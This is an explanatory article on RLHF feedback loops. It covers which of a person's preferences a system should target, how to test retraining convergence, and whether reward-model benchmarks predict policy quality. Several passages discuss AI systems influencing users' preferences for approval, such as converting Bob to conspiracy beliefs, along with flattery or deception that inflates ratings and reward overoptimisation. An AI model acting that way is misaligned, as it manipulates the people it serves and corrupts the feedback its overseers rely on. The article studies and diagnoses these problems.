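The GPT-4o episode looks mainly like a measurement failure. It lasted only a few days, and OpenAI reported no evidence that users' underlying preferences had changed. One setting in Williams and colleagues' study mixes the two problems. Users who are unsure whether to try something harmful ask the chatbot for advice, its answer influences what they do, and their experience then affects their ratings. In the simulation, harmful choices lead to good experiences, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

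### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function can change and the system's actions can influence it. The system then needs a rule for which version of the person's reward function to use when evaluating each action.

One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, he values each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a believer who values each at +100. If showing nothing is worth 0, the totals are:

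| Preferences that judge each showing | One showing | Three showings |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 | −300 |
| Current at each moment | −100 | +100 |
| Final | +100 | +300 |

Using Bob's initial preferences gives the intuitively right answer here. The system gains nothing from making him easier to please, because his later approval doesn't count. But initial preferences can be mistaken. A therapy chatbot that follows a client's initial preferences might keep encouraging the unhealthy thought patterns he came with, even after he begins to question them. Following initial preferences can also require the system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate living as one. A system that follows his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

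The case for using current preferences is that the person living through a moment should judge it. This respects changes of mind, and it is close to what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks over time. But a system can sacrifice some approval now to change a person so that they approve more later, as it does with Bob when it plans at least three steps ahead.

Shortening the planning horizon removes that incentive but can create others. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes trust later, so only a system with a short horizon would choose it. With a longer horizon, the system takes the lost trust into account, but it also has more time to benefit from changing the user. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction faces the same trade-off.

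Final preferences have the benefit of hindsight, since people often understand a choice better after living with its results. A student may come to value a course that seemed pointless, for example. But if only the last judgement counts, any influence that produces a favourable one counts as worthwhile, and the system would convert Bob even if it could act only once. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles this rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

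Considered preferences are those a person would have with better information, fewer biases or more time to reflect. Using them could correct for Bob's mistaken beliefs and the therapy client's habits without automatically favoring past or future preferences. But no one can observe them directly, so a developer has to decide which reflections count as improvements and may substitute their own values. Even if the developer chooses correctly, Derek's problem can remain, because satisfying a set of preferences can change the person so that they no longer have them.

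We can't tell which rule is right from the numbers alone. If the showings were piano lessons that Bob dislikes at first and later loves, the table would be the same, but many people would want the system to continue. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on facts that aren't in the rewards, such as whether the system deceived Bob and whether he agreed to be changed.

Carroll and colleagues also consider more cautious rules. One evaluates actions by the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This requires knowing how that person would have changed, and it rules out helping them improve further. Another allows a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about finds it at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, this permits only doing nothing, and it would also forbid the piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight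 rules they compare either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. A better rule may still exist, and they note that people often help one another acceptably without a general theory.

When developers retrain a reward model, their choice of data determines whether it targets people's initial or current preferences, often without their noticing. Fitting only the first batch of comparisons targets initial preferences, and fitting only the latest targets current ones. Pooling all batches averages preferences over time, so opposite preferences from before and after people used the model can cancel, just as opposite preferences from different groups of annotators can. To separate initial from current preferences, developers need to record when each person made a comparison and what that person had already seen.

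## Testing whether the loop has settled and whether the result is right

Evaluating a loop requires checking both that further rounds would change little and that the resulting model is good. The loop's own records can provide much of the evidence for the first check, but they can't show whether the model is good, because a loop also stops changing when it converges to a wrong answer.

### Checking that the loop has stopped moving

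The basic test needs a fixed set of inputs, chosen before the loop starts and kept out of training. After each round, the developer records the model's predictions on these inputs and computes the average squared change since the previous round. Comparing parameters instead can mislead, because two mixtures with swapped group names have different parameters but predict the same choices, and a neural network's weights can keep moving while its outputs barely change. Inputs from the latest deployment are also unsuitable because they change with the model. Hardt likewise measures the distance between models on a fixed reference distribution. For a reward model, the developer should compare score differences between answers to the same prompt, since the scores are only determined up to a constant.

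The loop can still be far from its fixed point when the change between rounds is small. If each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by q, the distance left after a round is q/(1 − q) times the latest change. For q = 0.5 the remaining distance equals the latest change, but for q = 0.95 it is 19 times as large.

Sampling noise causes the opposite problem by changing the model even after the loop has settled. To measure this noise, the developer can fit the model twice, on two independent samples collected under the same deployed model. If the models from successive rounds differ by no more than these two fits do, the changes may be due to noise alone.

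Comparing each model with the one from two rounds earlier also helps detect alternation. If a loop alternates between 0 and 1, the result changes by 1 every round but is always the same as it was two rounds earlier. A running average would hide this pattern.

Running the loop from different starting points can help distinguish changes caused by the loop from changes in its environment. Hardt proves that if the feedback is weak enough relative to the penalty, the gap between two runs in the same changing environment shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, even if neither run ever settles. If two runs agree but keep moving together, this suggests that the environment is changing. If they settle in different places, the result still depends on the starting point, as it does when restarts of a mixture model end at different optima. On a live platform, each run needs its own randomly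 assigned users, so the test requires many users.

### Estimating the feedback from two updates

A developer can sometimes work out where a loop is heading long before it gets there. In Hardt's model of retraining, a prediction f follows

f(next) = (s + b·f)/(1 + δ),

with signal s, feedback strength b and penalty δ. Subtracting one update from the next removes s, so each change is b/(1 + δ) times the change before it. Three successive predictions are then enough:

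1. Divide the second change by the first to get a ratio r.
2. Compute the feedback, b = (1 + δ)·r.
3. Compute the signal, s = (1 + δ)·(second prediction − r · first prediction).

Suppose the successive values are 0, 0.1 and 0.175, with δ = 1. The changes are 0.1 and 0.075, so r = 0.75, b = 1.5 and s = 2 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.2. The loop will converge to 0.2/(2 − 1.5) = 0.4. With many inputs, r is the sum over inputs of the second change times the first change, divided by the sum of the squared first changes. If the feedback differs between inputs, the developer has to compute a separate ratio for each.

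Hardt points out that a developer could use the same numbers to calculate the stable point of retraining without a penalty and move straight to it. But when b is above 1, as it is here, that point has the opposite sign to the signal, so a ranking should use the estimated signal instead.

The estimate fails if the environment also drifts. Suppose the signal rises from 0.2 to 0.22 before the second update. The third value becomes 0.185 instead of 0.175, the ratio rises to 0.85, and the developer concludes that b is 1.7 and the limit is 0.67. In fact b is still 1.5, and if the signal stays at 0.22, the limit is 0.44. One more round would expose this mistake, because the ratio would return to 0.75. A steady ratio over several rounds supports the estimate, but some patterns of drift could also produce a steady ratio.

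The feedback is best estimated early, while the changes between values are still large, because noise distorts the estimate more as the loop settles. In the example, an error of 0.005 in the third value changes the estimate of b from 1.5 to 1.6. Once the loop has reached 0.36, the next values are 0.37 and 0.3775, and the same error in the last one changes the estimate from 1.5 to 2.5.

### How uncertain the result is after several rounds

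Each round of retraining inherits errors from the round before. A model that is slightly off because of its finite sample brings about slightly different data, which then shift the next model. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence regions that account for this. For a model with one parameter, the variance follows

next variance = g² · current variance + sampling variance of the new round,

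where g is the amount by which the retrained model moves when the deployed model moves by one unit. If g is constant, the variance approaches the sampling variance divided by 1 − g². For g = 0.57, the correct interval is about 22% wider than one based only on the last round's data.

To estimate g, a developer can deploy slightly altered models and observe how the data change. This takes one altered model per parameter in each round, unless the developer already knows how the data respond. If the altered models run side by side, outside drift should affect them all alike, whereas Hardt's estimate compares data from different rounds, which drift may affect differently. The region for the stable point also needs a margin for the distance the loop still has to move.

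Gao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated lending markets, a simulation based on data about support for students, and a system that routes questions to a fast or slow mode of a language model. For the routing system, the mode that produced the best of five answers became the next training label. The table shows how often nominal 95% regions contained the stable point in 10,000 repetitions.

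| Setting | Average g | First fit only | Last round's error only | Inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Student support | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language model routing | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The first fit fails because its interval is centred on the result of one round instead of the stable point. The interval contains that one-round result about 95% of the time. Continuing to retrain removes most of the problem. Inherited error made a clear difference only under strong feedback, so a developer can use a rough estimate of g to decide whether the correction is worth making.

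The theory requires a strongly convex loss and data that change smoothly as the model changes, and the models in these tests had at most five parameters. A neural reward model has far too many parameters to deploy an altered version for each one. Even where the method applies, a narrow region around the stable point shows only that the developer has located that point precisely.

### Finding out whether the model causes the drift

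When the data change between rounds, the model may have caused the change, or it may have happened anyway. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with an experiment. Its method, CheckerBoard, divides the range of a feature into alternating bands and predicts 1 in some bands and 0 in the others, regardless of the true label. After a fixed number of cases, such as 1,000, it swaps the predictions. If predictions attract similar cases, the mix of cases should shift one way before the swap and the other way after it, whereas an outside trend is unlikely to reverse on the same schedule.

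A statistical test then compares how the density of cases changed where the assigned predictions were right and where they were wrong. Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to datasets about water quality and loans, and the method detected all but the weakest feedback almost every time. It failed on credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were positive. When there was no feedback, it raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment, although the test's significance level was 1%. A single detection is therefore weak evidence of feedback. No real dataset with known feedback was available, so the method's performance in practice remains untested.

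Ordinary drift detectors don't test for the same thing. ADWIN, which monitors the features, reliably detected feedback when the deployed model caused enough of it, but it can't distinguish feedback from changes the model didn't cause. DDM, which monitors the error rate, missed the feedback in every scenario, because feedback can make a model's predictions more accurate.

CheckerBoard has to run before the loop settles, since a stable model no longer changes the distribution of the data. It also deliberately misclassifies some cases, which may be unacceptable in lending or medicine. A chatbot developer could apply the same idea more gently by keeping a random group of users on the old model. If ratings shift equally in both groups, the new model is probably not the cause, provided the groups don't influence each other.

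### Checking the result against outside evidence

A developer needs evidence from outside the loop to judge whether it stopped in the right place, such as reference answers or comparisons by people whose choices never entered training. The test set should include answers that the current policy no longer writes, because otherwise the developer can't tell what training has lost. The distance between score distributions, which Wolf and colleagues track, can only serve as a warning.

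An automatic evaluator should at least differ from the reward model used in training. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares four reward models using the same prompts, starting policy and training settings in all four runs, with evaluators that are independent of the reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. Even a different evaluator may therefore share some of the errors it is supposed to catch if it comes from the same family as the reward model.

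### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

Training a policy is expensive, so developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it. They then used each one to choose the best of 16 answers from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average score on those tests was 0.87.

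Reinforcement learning gave different results. The same language model was trained with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the results were averaged over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, similar prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
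| The same, but trained on reversed preferences (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same family, different prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the individual scores, is about 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad models, it is about −0.72, mainly because the mismatched models scored high on the benchmark but trained poor policies. Among the nine well-matched models, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

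*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF results among top reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Their gold reward was itself a reward model, but they saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies.

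Shang and colleagues explain part of the gap by showing that some ranking errors do no harm and others even help. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes an answer's log-odds weight at the rate

probability of the answer · (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the rates are 0.014 for the best answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its rate becomes slightly negative and the best answer gains instead, but a benchmark would still count the error as a failure.

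Another version of accuracy ignores a misranking when the worse answers still score below the policy's average, because training rarely moves the policy towards such answers. This version usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with them were also below 0.4.

Two reward models with similar accuracy can lead to opposite results. In *R-Align* (2026), Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B did about equally well on three benchmarks, and the training reward rose steadily under both. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

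A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict policy quality better. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of good answers, only one of which meets a particular user's stated criteria. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject area. They report that scores on this benchmark correlate with policy quality much more strongly than scores on earlier benchmarks do, for both best-of-n sampling and PPO. However, they used the same kind of personal criteria to build the benchmark and judge the policies, which probably explains some of the correlation.

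Benchmark accuracy is thus useful for rejecting bad reward models and for choosing a reward model to select the best of several finished answers. For choosing between decent reward models for reinforcement learning, it is better to do a short training run with each and have outside evaluators judge the results.

### From symptom to cause

Most warning signs have several possible causes that need different fixes, so a developer should run a test that distinguishes between those causes before changing the loop.

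| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood stalls at a symmetric start | Identical groups stuck at a saddle point, or annotators who share the same tastes | Push the groups apart and run EM again. A higher likelihood means they were stuck. If they drift back together despite many choices per person, the tastes are probably the same. |
| Proxy reward rises while gold reward falls | Overoptimisation, or a flawed gold evaluator | Ask new people to compare answers from before and after the fall. If they prefer the earlier ones, the proxy is at fault. |
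| Output diversity falls | Concentration on correct answers, sharpening of the model's own favourites, or selection by users | Check accuracy on questions with known answers. If it hasn't risen, repeat a round from the same checkpoint without self-made targets, then without user-selected data, and see which change preserves variety. |
| Results alternate between rounds | Overshooting, a response that jumps at a threshold, or an outside cycle such as the seasons | Keep one model deployed for several rounds. If the data still alternate, the cycle is external. If not, take half-sized steps: overshooting should shrink smoothly, while a jump tends to persist near the threshold. |
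| Small changes never stop | Sampling noise, slow convergence, or outside drift | Fit twice under the same deployed model to measure noise. If the changes are larger, compare two runs: in slow convergence their movement fades, while under drift they keep moving together. |
| User ratings rise while independent ratings do not | Flattery or deception, changed tastes, or raters who don't know what users need | Show users any facts the model hid and ask again. Then give new users and independent raters the same context as long-term users. If only long-term users still rate the answers highly, their tastes may have changed. |
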